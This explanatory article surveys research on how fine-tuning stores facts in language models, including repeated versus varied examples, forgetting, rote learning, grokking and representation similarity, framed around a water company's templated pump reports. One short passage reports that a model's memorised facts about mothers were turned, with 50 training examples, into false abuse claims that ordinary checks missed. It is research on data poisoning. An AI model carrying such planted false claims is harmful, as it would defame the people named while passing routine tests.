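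Any model pretrained on the web might already have this habit, because its training data describes thousands of real celebrities in many different wordings. But in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, filling half of the training data with Wikipedia and books instead of the celebrities didn't help, and the celebrities helped less when their biographies followed a different format from the others. Allen-Zhu and Li also report that another group confirmed their findings on the pretrained Llama-7B. Pretraining probably reduces the problem for some data, but it may not have solved it for pump reports, which look nothing like a celebrity's press coverage.

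### One statement or many examples

In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on invented facts, most of which contradict common knowledge. One is that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. They taught each fact in one of two ways. Repeated statement training repeated the same sentence in two fixed formats. Varied example training used 24 different examples, including rewordings, questions with answers, consequences of the fact in some situation, and contrasts with what people normally believe.

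The model then answered new questions of five types. Recall and paraphrase questions only require the model to state the fact. Application questions require it to act on the fact, for instance by saying how to make solid Zorvathine liquid. Composition questions require it to combine the fact with something else it has learned, and counterfactual questions are about how the fact departs from the usual rule. Another language model graded every answer twice, once strictly, requiring the conclusion that the question called for, and once leniently, requiring only the relevant fact.

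Suppose the question is whether a Zorvathine vessel would stay solid while holding liquid nitrogen. An answer that Zorvathine melts below −10 °C passes the lenient grade. To pass the strict grade, the answer must state that the vessel would melt. The difference between the two scores estimates how often a model can state a fact but not use it.

Lenient accuracy was 26 to 28 points higher than strict accuracy after training on repeated statements, and 3 to 4 points higher after training on varied examples. These ranges cover LoRA on both models and full fine-tuning on the smaller one. On questions that require using the fact, strict accuracy was also higher after varied examples, so the small gap doesn't mean that the model neither states nor uses its facts.

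When O'Neill and colleagues extended training on repeated statements from 24 steps to 192, recall and paraphrase accuracy stayed high, but accuracy on application, composition and counterfactual questions did not consistently improve. This is strong evidence that the models did not simply need longer training.

The varied examples included consequences of the fact, so the model might have trained on conclusions much like those in the test. To check this, O'Neill and colleagues replaced those examples with 24 prompts that only asked for the fact or restated it. With 192 training steps in both cases, the gap fell from 27.4 points to 5.4, so most of the benefit came from variety in the wording and not from worked applications. This is encouraging for anyone with a table of facts, because rewording a fact is much easier than working out what follows from it.

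This design is harder to apply to the water company because each fact had its own training run, so in the repeated condition the model spent the whole run producing one sentence. It may have learned to give that sentence in reply to almost anything, which would pass the lenient test and fail the strict one. A run on 5,000 different pump reports can't teach a model to repeat one report, but it could teach the model to answer every question in the form of a report.

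### Facts the model stops using

O'Neill and colleagues also taught the 4-billion-parameter model twenty facts in sequence, merging each LoRA update into the weights before starting on the next fact. After the twentieth, they tested the model on the first nineteen, leaving out the counterfactual questions. Under strict grading, it answered 1% of the questions correctly when every fact had been taught with repeated statements, and 46% when every fact had been taught with varied examples. On a second set of facts, the figures were 2.9% and 36.8%.

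They compared these with distillation, in which the model learned to match the predictions of a copy of itself that had the fact in its prompt. The prompts were as varied as those in the varied examples, but the model retained between 13% and 31%, depending on the version of the method. Training directly on varied examples worked best.

One might expect a fact to last longer if the model learned it well in the first place, but this was not the case. In another experiment, O'Neill and colleagues taught the model an original fact in one way or the other and then ten later facts in one way or the other. They repeated this for 24 original facts. The table shows strict accuracy on the original fact at the end:

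| Training on the original fact | Ten later facts as repeated statements | Ten later facts as varied examples |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated statement | 9.0% | 47.8% |
| Varied examples | 7.8% | 44.2% |

How the model learned the original fact made no clear difference, but how it learned the later ones changed the result by nearly 38 points. A company that fine-tunes its model every month on new reports from the same template could therefore damage the model's access to facts it learned earlier, even those it learned from good training data.

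The models retained some trace of the old facts. O'Neill and colleagues tracked the log-probability of a standard sentence stating each fact and measured how much of the increase from the original training remained. After all twenty rounds of repeated statements, the model failed every question about a fact in 54 cases. In the median of these cases, 69% of the increase remained. A sentence's log-probability is its loss with the sign reversed, so someone monitoring the loss on old training sentences would have seen most of the improvement intact for facts the model could no longer answer any questions about.

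In these 54 cases, 68.8% of the wrong answers contained material from a fact that the model had learned later. This suggests that newer facts were displacing older ones in the model's answers, and that the model still partly retained the older ones. O'Neill and colleagues call this evidence indirect because they did not show that anyone could recover the old answers. A comparison with invented sentences that the model had never trained on would also help, because twenty rounds of training on short factual statements may raise the probability of such statements generally. In that case, part of the remaining 69% would be template learning.

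The better retention with varied examples may instead be due to smaller weight changes. Training on one sentence for 24 steps changes the weights more than 24 steps spread over different examples, and larger changes tend to cause more forgetting. O'Neill and colleagues did not control for this. Even with varied examples, the average score on a small set of general questions fell from 81.0% to 62.3% after twenty rounds of training. The model could still use a fact given in its prompt, with 77.4% strict accuracy on application and composition questions, well above its accuracy when relying on its weights.

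### When rote learning worked

*Rote Learning Considered Useful* (Wu, Das and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct challenge to the case for variety. It argues that rote memorisation can be a good foundation for using facts, and that a model needs very little further training to use the facts it has memorised.

In one experiment, researchers taught Qwen2.5-1.5B 100 invented facts for each of five relations, such as a book's author or a person's mother. In the first phase, the model trained for 20 epochs on strings such as "Gene Finley [X] Cody Ross", where [X] is a meaningless new token added to the vocabulary. Each relation had its own token. In the second phase, the model trained for one epoch on 50 of the facts in each relation, phrased as ordinary prompts with one wording per relation. The researchers then tested the other 50 facts with ten new wordings.

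The model answered 36% of the test prompts correctly after the first phase and 76% after the second. Seven other models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, improved in the same way. In some of the runs on authors, the second phase used just one fact and one prompt for eight epochs, and the model still answered about 75% of the test prompts correctly.

Longer rote learning also made the facts easier to use later. The table gives results for the authors, with 50 facts and one prompt in the second phase:

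| Epochs of rote learning | Probability of the right author after the meaningless token | Correct answers to new prompts after the second phase | Probability of the right author after new prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.12 | 35% | 0.08 |
| 6 | 0.94 | 89% | 0.41 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 98% | 0.62 |
| 20 | 1.00 | 98% | 0.69 |

After 6 epochs, the model already gave each correct author a probability close to 1 in the training format, so the training loss could hardly fall further. Training for 14 more epochs still raised the probability of the correct author after new prompts from 0.41 to 0.69. Models with almost the same training loss can therefore differ considerably in how readily a little further training makes their facts usable.

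These scores need some care, because Wu and colleagues counted an answer as correct if the right name appeared anywhere in the next 50 tokens. A model could pass by reciting its training string in reply. They also measured how often the model gave the right name a higher probability than a list of wrong ones, with 100 options per fact. The table shows both measures, averaged over five random seeds, for the same two phases:

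| Prompt | Right name in the output, before and after the second phase | Right name chosen from the list, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Subject with the meaningless token | 100%, 99% | 92%, 92% |
| Subject alone | 100%, 97% | 38%, 46% |
| The prompt used in the second phase | 52%, 95% | 70%, 90% |
| Ten new prompts | 38%, 75% | 35%, 57% |
| Subject followed by unrelated small talk | 3%, 26% | 17%, 21% |

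After rote learning, the model produced the right name every time it was given the subject alone, even though the probability of that name as the immediate continuation was close to zero. Presumably the model wrote the meaningless token first and then the name. After the second phase, it also produced the right name in a quarter of its replies to small talk about the weather or favourite colours. The improvement on new prompts is real, since it also appears on the list measure, but a rise from 35% to 57% is smaller than the headline figures suggest.

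### Why the results differ

Experiments by Wu and colleagues and by Allen-Zhu and Li had almost the same design. In each, a model learned facts in a single form and was then trained on questions about half of them. The model correctly answered 76% of the questions about the remaining half in one experiment, but only 9.7% in the other.

The most likely reason is the position of the fact. In "Gene Finley [X] Cody Ross", only the subject and the relation token come before the answer, so the model has to link the answer to those. In the biographies, up to five other attributes come between the name and the answer. The birth date, which came directly after the name, was the only attribute that the single-biography model could often recall. If so, a single form is harmful only when the same unrelated details always come before the answer.

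The other differences between the two experiments probably contribute to the gap. Wu and colleagues started from pretrained models, used 500 facts instead of several hundred thousand, and graded answers more generously. These two experiments don't show how much of the gap each difference explains. However, the earlier findings reportedly also hold for Llama-7B, which is evidence against pretraining being the whole explanation.

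Wu and colleagues also tested training without the meaningless token, and the results limit how far their work applies to a company with ordinary templates. When the first phase used only subjects and answers, without marking the relation between them, the second phase barely improved performance on new prompts. When the first phase used an ordinary sentence instead of the token, the second phase taught the model a new wording but worsened its performance on the original one, and its accuracy on the test prompts fell. This last case is closest to the company's situation, because its reports use ordinary sentences. The token seems to help because it has no earlier meaning for the second phase to disturb.

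Wu and colleagues and O'Neill and colleagues disagree less than their titles suggest. O'Neill and colleagues' models trained on repeated statements had no second phase, and given the finding that old facts keep a raised likelihood, a little more training might have made those facts usable. O'Neill and colleagues also found that repetition was enough for recall and paraphrase, which is mostly what Wu and colleagues tested. In both studies, models have difficulty when they must do more with a fact than recall or paraphrase it.

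Wu and colleagues tried two such tasks. In the first, the model had to reverse a fact by naming the child when given the mother. After rote learning and some training on reversed examples, it did this for 26% of the mothers in the remaining facts, compared with 1% for ordinary fine-tuning. In the second, it had to combine two facts, such as who someone's mother is and where her child studied. Accuracy was 14% both without rote learning and after 15 epochs of it, and rose to 36% after 20. Multiple-choice accuracy was 16% after both 15 and 20 epochs, so the 36% is weak evidence that deeper memorisation helps. With the original facts in the prompt, the same model scored 100% on reversal and 95% on combination, so it could clearly do the reasoning but had trouble retrieving the facts from its weights.

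The two groups disagree about whether extra repetition is worth the computation. O'Neill and colleagues found that it brought no consistent gain on the harder questions, while Wu and colleagues found that it made the second phase more effective. Both could be right if repetition is useful only when training on other wordings follows. With the same number of training tokens and one ordinary prompt, the two-phase method did far better than standard fine-tuning. With ten different prompts, both methods reached about 90%, so standard fine-tuning on varied prompts can match the two-phase method, but it used twice as many tokens.

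Memorised facts can also be converted easily into harmful claims. After the model had memorised 100 harmless facts about mothers, Wu and colleagues trained it on 50 examples that turned "A is the mother of B" into a claim that A was abusing B. The model then made the same claim about the other 50 pairs. It still answered the ordinary question about mothers correctly, so checking only that question would not have revealed the change.

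### Bare facts and long documents

If position is the main problem, rewording should matter less for facts that stand alone in a short sentence. *How to inject knowledge efficiently?* offers some support for this. Its models trained on each fact 100 times, either in one template or spread evenly over ten, with ordinary web text in between. The templates were short, such as "The capital of SUBJECT is OBJECT", so few words separated the subject from the object. Using ten templates gave a clear benefit only to the smallest models, and the benefit shrank as models grew towards 3 billion parameters. Using 100 templates once each made no significant difference.

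This experiment measured retention more than use. After a plain question about the fact, the model had to give the right answer a higher probability than three wrong ones, so a weak association with the right answer could be enough to pass. The test had no questions like the application questions on which models trained on repeated statements did badly. The models also started from random weights. The result suggests that large models can retain a simple fact without varied wording, but it doesn't show that varied wording is unnecessary.

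In the same experiment, retention first improved and then fell as the number of insertions per fact rose from 10 towards 10,000. It eventually dropped below the level of models that had never trained on the facts. Retention peaked at fewer repetitions in larger models.

Long documents, in which many details come before any given fact, are at the other extreme. In *From Style to Facts*, Zhao, Awasthi and Haghtalab (2025) fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Pro with LoRA on 259 Wikipedia articles about sport and weather in 2024, after the model's training data ended. After 40 epochs the loss had converged, but the model correctly answered only 11% of questions about facts in the articles. Encyclopedia articles are not templated text, but this result clearly shows that training loss can converge while the model gains little usable knowledge.

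To find out what made the difference, Zhao and colleagues built smaller datasets that presented the same kinds of facts in the form of question-answer pairs, articles, conversations or worked reasoning. Each fact had about 10,000 characters of training text in every format. They tested every model on several tasks and kept only questions that the original model answered correctly five times out of five when its prompt contained the information.

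Models generally did best when the test resembled their training data, but models trained on question-answer pairs completed articles better than models trained on articles did. Training on articles, in turn, gave little help with questions. Zhao and colleagues say this asymmetry is hard to explain, since both formats carried about the same amount of information. The position of the facts may be part of the reason, because a question leads directly to one fact, while an article surrounds it with dozens of others.

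Question-answer pairs helped less with reasoning. Models that could answer a direct question about a fact often failed to use that fact as a step in a longer argument. Training on worked reasoning produced the best scores on reasoning tasks, but even those were fairly low. Direct questions are therefore a necessary test for a templated fine-tune, but they are not enough if the company wants the model to plan repairs.

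They also found that accuracy fell steadily as the number of facts rose from 20 to 4,000, although the amount of training text grew in proportion, and that numbers were harder to learn than categories. Both findings matter for data drawn from tables. The models' wrong numbers were nearly always of the right order of magnitude, such as 912 donors for a legal campaign that had 578. A model that had learned only the range of values in a slot would make the same kind of mistake, so a plausible date or pump number should get no credit unless it is exactly right.

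## Why equal loss permits different internal representations

Allen-Zhu and Li's single-biography model predicted its training text almost perfectly, but it had linked people's employers to their birth dates and universities instead of to their names. The training loss did not show this, because any language model's loss on a text depends only on the probabilities the model gives to the true tokens. A change inside the network that preserves those probabilities also preserves the loss, even if the network now stores its information differently or would answer other questions differently.

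### The same probabilities from different activations

In its last step, a language model multiplies a list of activations, $h$, by an output matrix, $W$. The result, $z = Wh$, contains one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities:

$$q_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Now take any invertible matrix $A$. Because $A^{-1}A$ is the identity,

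$$Wh = (WA^{-1})(Ah)$$

A second network with activations $Ah$ and output matrix $WA^{-1}$ would therefore have the same logits, probabilities and loss on every text.

Suppose the first entry of $h$ is 2 because the report is about Thornby, and the second is 1 because the pump is old. If $A$ replaces them with their sum and difference, the activations become 3 and 1, and each depends on both the station and the pump's age. An output row that used only the first entry can instead take half of each new entry, which gives 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 1 = 2, as before.

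This difference is mostly harmless, because any linear probe that reads the station from $h$ has an exact counterpart that reads it from $Ah$. It matters more to someone who interprets neurons one at a time. A real transformer normalises its activations before the output matrix, which rules out some choices of $A$ but leaves many others.

*When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) restates a proof that if two models give exactly the same probabilities on every possible input, and their vectors are varied enough to span the whole space, then their last-layer activations can differ only by a linear transformation. It then proves that two models' output probabilities can be arbitrarily close on average even when no linear map relates their activations.

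Suppose each token's row of $W$ is a vector of the same length, and the activations for each context point most nearly in the direction of the right token's vector. If the vectors are reassigned among the tokens and the activations are moved to match, the right token is still the most probable in every context, and only the order of the wrong tokens changes. Longer vectors push the right token's probability towards one, so the wrong tokens matter less. In a simulated pair of models, increasing the vectors' length from 3 to 18 cut the divergence between their probabilities from 0.89 to 0.0001, while a measure of linear similarity that can reach 1 stayed at about 0.001 or below.

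The training loss of both models can approach zero in this way only if each context has one correct next token. The fixed words of a template meet that condition, so the result applies best to the tokens on which a templated fine-tune has its lowest loss. But the result proves only that such pairs of models exist, and training might rarely produce them. When Nielsen and colleagues trained two image classifiers that differed only in their random initialization, one placed trucks between cars and ships, and the other placed them between cars and horses. Their test losses were 1.19 and 1.18. However, these networks had to fit ten categories into two dimensions, and their output probabilities differed a good deal, so they were not a near-identical pair. In another toy task, wider networks learned more similar representations.

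### A lookup table and a rule

Networks that differ only by $A$ produce the same output for every input. Someone who fine-tunes on templates has more reason to worry about networks that agree only on the training texts.

Suppose every pump whose number begins with 44 is at Thornby, and similar rules cover the other stations. One model stores 5,000 separate pairs of pump and station, and another stores the rules. If both give the right station a probability of 0.99 in every training report, their losses on the station slot are identical, but only the model with the rules can use a new pump's number to predict its station.

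Testing on new records doesn't always distinguish a model that learned the rule from one that stored a table. When the fourth field of the worked example determines the fifth, the table covers almost every new record, so even the held-out loss would match. The models would differ only on a value that neither had trained on, or in later training. If the company changed its numbering scheme, the model with the rule might need a few examples of the change, while the model with the table would need a new entry for every part.

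### Why the gradient fades

Even if two solutions have equal loss, training might still lead to one and not the other. That depends on what moves the weights. For a single token, the derivative of the loss with respect to each logit is the predicted probability minus the target:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_k} = q_k - p_k$$

The target $p_k$ is 1 for the true token and 0 for all others. The gradient for the activations is $W^\top(q-p)$, where $q-p$ is the error, and the gradients for earlier weights follow from it by the chain rule. A token that the model predicts with near certainty therefore contributes almost nothing to the gradient of any weight. For the true token, the size of the error is $1-q = 1-e^{-\ell}$, where $\ell$ is the token's loss, so the error is almost equal to the loss when $\ell$ is small.

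The table applies this to the worked example, where each record has 50 fixed tokens and 10 slot tokens. It treats every token as having the average loss of its group.

| What the model has learned | Error per fixed token | Error per slot token | Total error per record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.86 | 0.98 | 53 |
| The wording and the value pools | 0.02 | 0.97 | 11 |
| The wording and every training record | 0.02 | 0.10 | 1.9 |

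The totals are a rough guide to which tokens drive the gradient, since contributions from different tokens can cancel or reinforce one another. At first, most of the gradient comes from the wording. Once the model has learned the wording and the value pools, nine tenths of the remaining error is on the slots, where the model can reduce it either by storing each record or by learning a rule. Once the model can recite every record, little error remains, so training does little to make it learn the rule as well.

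Small gradients don't necessarily mean small steps. Most fine-tunes use Adam or its variant AdamW, which divide each gradient by a running average of its recent size. Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen (2026), in *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy*, write the AdamW update as

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\left(\frac{\hat m}{\sqrt{\hat v}+\epsilon} + \lambda\theta\right)$$

where $\hat m$ is a running average of the gradient, $\hat v$ a running average of its square, $\eta$ the learning rate and $\lambda$ the strength of weight decay. If all the gradients shrink together, the fraction hardly changes until they are about as small as $\epsilon$, which is usually $10^{-8}$. So the weights can go on moving after the loss has almost vanished. In a batch with both certain and uncertain tokens, though, the uncertain ones still determine the direction.

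When every token is nearly certain, the easiest way for a model to lower the loss is to become more certain. Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, measured this in small networks trained on modular arithmetic. Once the networks reached 100% accuracy on their training data, their updates lined up strongly with a direction that multiplies all the logits by a constant. Moving in this direction lowers the loss without changing any of the model's top choices. When Prieto and colleagues removed that direction from the updates, the networks quickly learned the general rule, which normally took them much longer. The rest of the update was therefore enough to learn the rule, and the growth in confidence had been delaying it.

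Rounding can reduce the true token's gradient to zero. Standard programs compute this gradient by subtracting 1 from the token's probability, which the computer may have rounded to 1. According to Barron and colleagues, this rounding happens at a probability of about 99.6% in the 16-bit format bfloat16. In 32-bit arithmetic, it happens only when the chance of a wrong token is below about one in 16 million. A fine-tune that calculates its loss in 32 bits should rarely reach that point within a few passes through the data.

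### What still moves the weights

Weight decay, the $\lambda\theta$ in the update, shrinks every weight a little at each step, whatever the loss. If a table and a rule fit the training data equally well but the rule needs smaller weights, weight decay favours the rule. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a 2026 survey of work on models' inner mechanisms, describes an influential account in which memorising and generalising circuits compete in this way.

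The effect of weight decay depends on its strength and on the length of training. The best-known experiments on delayed learning used $\lambda = 1$ and a learning rate of 0.001. Over 10,000 steps, those settings alone would shrink an unused weight by a factor of about 22,000. The water company's three passes take fewer than 1,000 steps with 16 reports per batch. With a learning rate of 0.0001 and $\lambda = 0.01$, weight decay would shrink an unused weight by less than 0.1%. In a LoRA run, it also acts only on the adapter, so it pulls the model back towards its original weights without simplifying them. Weight decay is therefore unlikely to turn a lookup table into a rule in an ordinary fine-tune.

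Optimiser noise is another possible driver. Each training step uses a small batch, so its gradient differs from the average over all the data. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, proved that this noise continues to move a language model even when its loss can't go any lower. At the entropy floor, individual tokens still produce large errors that cancel only on average. The resulting drift follows

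$$\frac{d\theta}{d\tau} = -\frac{1}{4}\nabla_\Gamma \operatorname{Tr}\left[\nabla^2 L(\theta)\right]$$

where $\Gamma$ is the set of all weights with the minimum loss, and $\nabla_\Gamma$ is the gradient along that set. The trace measures how sharply the loss rises, overall, when the weights shift slightly. So the noise carries the model towards flatter places among solutions that all have the same loss.

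The proof assumes plain stochastic gradient descent with a tiny learning rate, one fresh example per step, and minimum-loss solutions that form a smooth connected surface. Larger batches slow the drift in proportion to their size. A templated fine-tune breaks these assumptions because it repeats a finite set of records. There is plenty of noise while the model cannot yet predict the slot values, but once it has memorised them, even its errors on individual records are small and the noise largely disappears.

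### Equal pretraining loss, unequal transfer

The same paper contains the clearest early experiments on whether equal loss means equal usefulness. Liu and colleagues needed text whose entropy floor they could calculate, so they generated separate datasets from a random grammar, a simple process with hidden states, and the language model OPT restricted to 2,000 common tokens. They could generate as much text as they liked, which ruled out overfitting as an explanation. They trained models, mostly transformers with 2 million to 730 million parameters, to fill in masked tokens.

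To measure transfer, they froze a trained model and fitted a linear classifier to its activations. On the grammar data, the classifier had to identify hidden symbols in the tree that generated each sentence. They compared a 235-million-parameter transformer trained normally with one of the same size trained with an extra objective, designed to worsen transfer without changing the loss. They also tested a "lookup table", a hypothetical model whose activations are the correct probabilities for every token and which therefore has the lowest possible loss by definition.

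| Model | Pretraining loss | Accuracy on task A | Accuracy on task B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal training | 3.204 | 89.9% | 49.2% |
| Training designed to damage transfer | 3.206 | 83.1% | 42.3% |
| Lookup table | 3.196 | 71.2% | 39.7% |

The model with the best loss transferred worst. The two real transformers differ by about 7 points on each task, although their losses differ by only 0.002. These results show that models with nearly equal loss can differ this much in transfer. They are weaker evidence of how often ordinary training produces such models, since one of the three was sabotaged and another, the lookup table, was never trained. A linear classifier may also be a poor way to extract information from raw probabilities.

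Two other comparisons, which involve only normal training, show smaller differences. Among models that had almost reached the loss floor, larger ones did better than smaller ones by 6.9 points on the grammar data, 4.5 on the hidden-state data and 2.0 on the OPT data. Accuracy also kept rising after the loss had converged, by 1.6 points in one run and 4.0 in another, as the models moved to flatter regions. The sabotaged transformer was in a much sharper region than the normal one, with a trace of 19.3 versus 8.0. This correlation between flatness and transfer comes from a few small settings and doesn't prove that flatness is the cause. A 2026 retest of flat minima in fine-tuning is relevant to choosing a checkpoint.

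In one very simple case, Liu and colleagues proved a link between how flat a solution is and how well it transfers to another task. The case also shows how a rule and a table can have equal loss. The training strings contain equal numbers of left and right brackets, with one bracket masked. A network can find the missing bracket by counting the others. If there is one more right bracket than left, the missing one is a left. This rule needs only two neurons. The network can also act as a table, using many neurons with random weights and combining their outputs to give the correct answer on the masked strings. Both solutions have zero training loss, but the flattest solution is the counting rule. After a little further training of its output layer, the network that learned this rule can also count the imbalance between left and right brackets in arbitrary strings.

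### Learning that the loss curve misses

The experiments so far compared models with equal loss from different runs or of different sizes. A single run can also have equal loss at different times but different internal representations. The best-known example is grokking, in which a network fits its training data early and learns the general rule much later. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) first reported it in *Grokking*. They trained small transformers on tables of operations such as division modulo 97, representing each number as an arbitrary symbol and leaving half of the table out of the training set.

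The network got nearly all its training equations right in under 1,000 steps. It showed very little sign of solving the held-out half until 100,000 steps, and needed almost a million to solve it perfectly. In between, the loss on the held-out half rose before it fell. At 10,000 steps the network had memorised its data, but anyone who stopped training then would have wrongly concluded that it could learn nothing more from them.

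That run used no weight decay, though adding it more than halved the data the network needed compared with most other changes tested. Random noise in the updates also helped. Long training doesn't always produce a general rule. For one of the operations, the networks never learned one within the training budget, even with 95% of the table to train on.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what changes inside such a network. They trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers and take the remainder after dividing by 113, using 30% of all pairs. The finished network turns each number into an angle on a circle, so that adding numbers becomes adding rotations. It then scores each candidate answer $c$ with terms of the form

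$$\cos\left(\frac{2\pi k}{113}(a+b-c)\right)$$

which are largest when $c$ is the right answer. It uses only five values of $k$, its key frequencies. Removing them from the network's final calculation made it worse than guessing, while removing all the other frequencies slightly improved it.

This let them monitor the rule throughout training by deleting the five frequencies from the logits at each point and measuring the loss on the training data again. The loss should rise if the network was relying on the rule, but change little if it was relying on memory.

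| Epochs | Ordinary training loss | Test loss | Training loss without the key frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | Falls | High | Falls |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | Flat | Flat | Rises |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | Low | Falls suddenly | Levels off |

For 8,000 epochs, the network shifted from memorisation to the rule while ordinary training and test loss stayed flat. Test loss dropped only when weight decay removed the memorised part, which had been interfering with answers on new pairs. This evidence is unusually strong because Nanda and colleagues knew the network's algorithm and could remove it. They could do that only for a tiny network on a single arithmetic task, and only after training had finished, since nobody knew the key frequencies in advance.

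Their networks didn't learn the rule without weight decay or another form of regularisation. Prieto and colleagues traced such failures largely to rounding, which had reduced the gradients to zero. When they replaced softmax with a function that avoids this problem, networks learned the rule without weight decay, even as their weights grew. Weight decay is therefore one way to keep the network changing, but it isn't essential.

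Grokking is unlikely in a templated fine-tune, which is much shorter than the training runs that show it and includes many facts that follow no rule. *Omnigrok* (2022) found grokking with images, film reviews and molecules, but it was weaker and needed an unusual set-up. The delay in generalizing also disappears with enough data, because the training and test losses then fall together. Still, a flat loss in fine-tuning doesn't show that the network has stopped changing.

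Zucchet and colleagues found a similar mismatch using invented biographies, which are much closer to pump reports. They suspected that while the loss was on a plateau, the models were learning to attend to the person's name.

They tested this by training a reference model and saving copies of it during training. They then trained a new model from scratch, making it use the attention patterns of one saved copy throughout its training. Patterns from later in the flat stretch let the new model learn faster, and patterns from after it removed the flat stretch. Patterns from the first 500 or 1,000 steps were worse than those of an untrained network. Early on, the model attended mainly to the words that indicate the type of fact, such as "is a native of", which help it guess a likely city but don't identify the person.

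Changing the attention patterns changed the speed of learning, so this experiment shows a causal effect. It also shows that learning a template can briefly interfere with learning facts. The gradient argument doesn't apply in the same way here, because the loss flattened well above zero. The errors on the slots were large, but the network could not yet pass them back to the names.

With some optimisers, a network's representation can also change without the loss falling. In *Can Representation Learning Decouple from Loss Minimization?*, Kumar (2026) studied Muon, an optimiser whose steps stay the same length however small the gradient becomes. In the version he analysed, the update keeps the directions of each weight matrix's gradient but gives them all equal strength. He trained small "student" networks to imitate a "teacher" network that responds to only a few directions in its input. With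 large steps, the loss bounced between two levels for thousands of steps, and in some runs the average loss stayed flat or rose while the student's most important input directions moved closer to the teacher's.

In all 33 set-ups, the student was already aligned with the teacher during the bouncing or still becoming aligned. In the six clearest cases, keeping only the learned directions and refitting the output layer cut the loss by a factor of 5 to 11, so the student had learned something useful. But Kumar used the whole dataset at every step, an exact form of the update and no momentum. The approximation that Muon uses in practice disrupted the effect in deeper networks, as did the momentum settings he tried. For now, this is evidence that the effect can happen, but it isn't a reason to expect it in a fine-tune with AdamW.

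### Fractured or convergent representations

If many internal arrangements can give the same outputs, it matters which ones training tends to find, and researchers disagree about this. Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) argue in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* that ordinary training tends to produce disorganised networks even when their outputs are perfect. They call the result a fractured entangled representation, in which the network handles one concept with several separate mechanisms (fractured) and things that should be independent affect one another (entangled).

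Kumar and colleagues' main example is a picture of a skull. A small network takes the coordinates of a pixel and returns its colour, so the picture shows the network's output for every possible input. The original network came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by choosing the ones they liked over many generations. Kumar and colleagues then trained a second network by gradient descent to draw the same skull. It had the same architecture but started from random weights, and its picture looks identical to the original.

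Drawing each neuron's activity as a picture makes the difference easy to see. In the Picbreeder network, the left and right sides match from the early layers onwards, and separate neurons correspond to features such as the eyes and mouth. In the trained network, the two sides don't match until the output. Changing a single weight in the Picbreeder network could widen the mouth or make the skull wink, while changing one in the trained network distorted the picture. This disorder was not just a result of mixed-up neurons, like the sums and differences produced by $A$, because it remained when Kumar and colleagues looked along other directions in the activations. They also found it in two other pictures.

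This is a stronger case than the table and the rule, which differ on new pumps, because no test of the outputs could tell these networks apart. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) points out that two representations can be equivalent on observed data and still behave differently when someone intervenes on them. But the experiments cover only a few pictures, and the comparison networks came from years of human selection, which may explain their tidiness. A network that draws one skull is also very different from a language model. To extend the argument to language models, Kumar and colleagues cite cases such as GPT-3, whose ability to add up objects depended on what the objects were. They accept that such errors fade in larger models, and argue that the internal disorder could persist. That may be true, but it makes their hypothesis hard to test from behaviour.

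The opposing evidence comes from much more ordinary networks. In *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021) joined the lower layers of one trained image classifier to the upper layers of another. They froze both parts and trained only a simple layer between them. Roughly like $A$, this layer translates one network's activations into a form the other can use. If the two networks had learned incompatible features, a simple layer should not be able to translate between them.

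Bansal and colleagues conclude that successful networks learn similar representations. They could join networks with different random starts at any layer with at most about 3 points of extra error. The extra error was at most 5 points when one network had learned from labels and the other without them. Joining an untrained network to a trained one worked badly, especially at later layers, so the connecting layer was not learning the task by itself. Lower layers from networks that were wider, trained longer or trained on more data could even improve a weaker network.

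A stronger claim is the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues put forward in 2024. It holds that more capable models converge on a shared model of reality, even if one learns from images and another from text. The evidence is that such models increasingly agree on which items in a collection are most alike. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, compare this with three later studies that drew different conclusions:

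- Gröger and colleagues corrected for the similarity that randomly paired items would show. Agreement on close neighbours still grew with model size, but agreement on the overall layout mostly did not.
- Koepke and colleagues used larger collections, where agreement on a fixed number of neighbours collapsed, and concluded that the shared structure is coarse.
- You and colleagues compared the shortest networks of links connecting all the items, and reported agreement on a larger scale too.

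Shi and colleagues argue that these studies conflict mainly because they measure different things. For example, nearest neighbours are closer together in a larger collection, so the same test becomes stricter as the collection grows. They also found that the correction used by Gröger and colleagues could itself remove a trend. For one family of language models, it changed an association with size from 0.68 to −0.85. They consider convergence on the overall layout an open question. Their theory of why separately trained models agree held up in simplified models, but several of its predictions failed on real networks.

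The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Stitching and neighbour tests show that networks trained on broad data make similar information available about typical inputs. They don't show whether a network computes that information once or in several disconnected ways. A stitched network only has to classify ordinary images, which a fractured network could also do. The skull experiment shows that a network with disordered internal representations can produce perfect outputs, but it doesn't show that such disorder is common in large models or harms them.

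Neither kind of evidence comes from fine-tuning on templates. Two fine-tunes of the same open model start from identical weights, so they would probably score as very similar on any general test, whatever they had learned about the pumps. A comparison would have to focus on what fine-tuning added, such as whether both models' activations after "pump 4417" encode the pump's station. Fine-tuning on templates also lacks most of the conditions that seem to favour convergence. The successful networks in these studies learned from large and varied data, while 5,000 reports from one template do little to make a model connect a pump's number with anything except the next slot.

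## Examining what a fine-tuned model has stored

The water company can test whether its model has linked pump 4417 to Thornby by asking it questions in new words or by looking for the link in its activations. The second method takes several steps, each of which can give a convincing result for the wrong reason. An investigator chooses a piece of information, collects activations on suitable texts, trains a probe to read the information from them and compares the probe with controls. Finally, the investigator changes the activations and checks whether the model's answers change too.

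### Choosing the information and the texts

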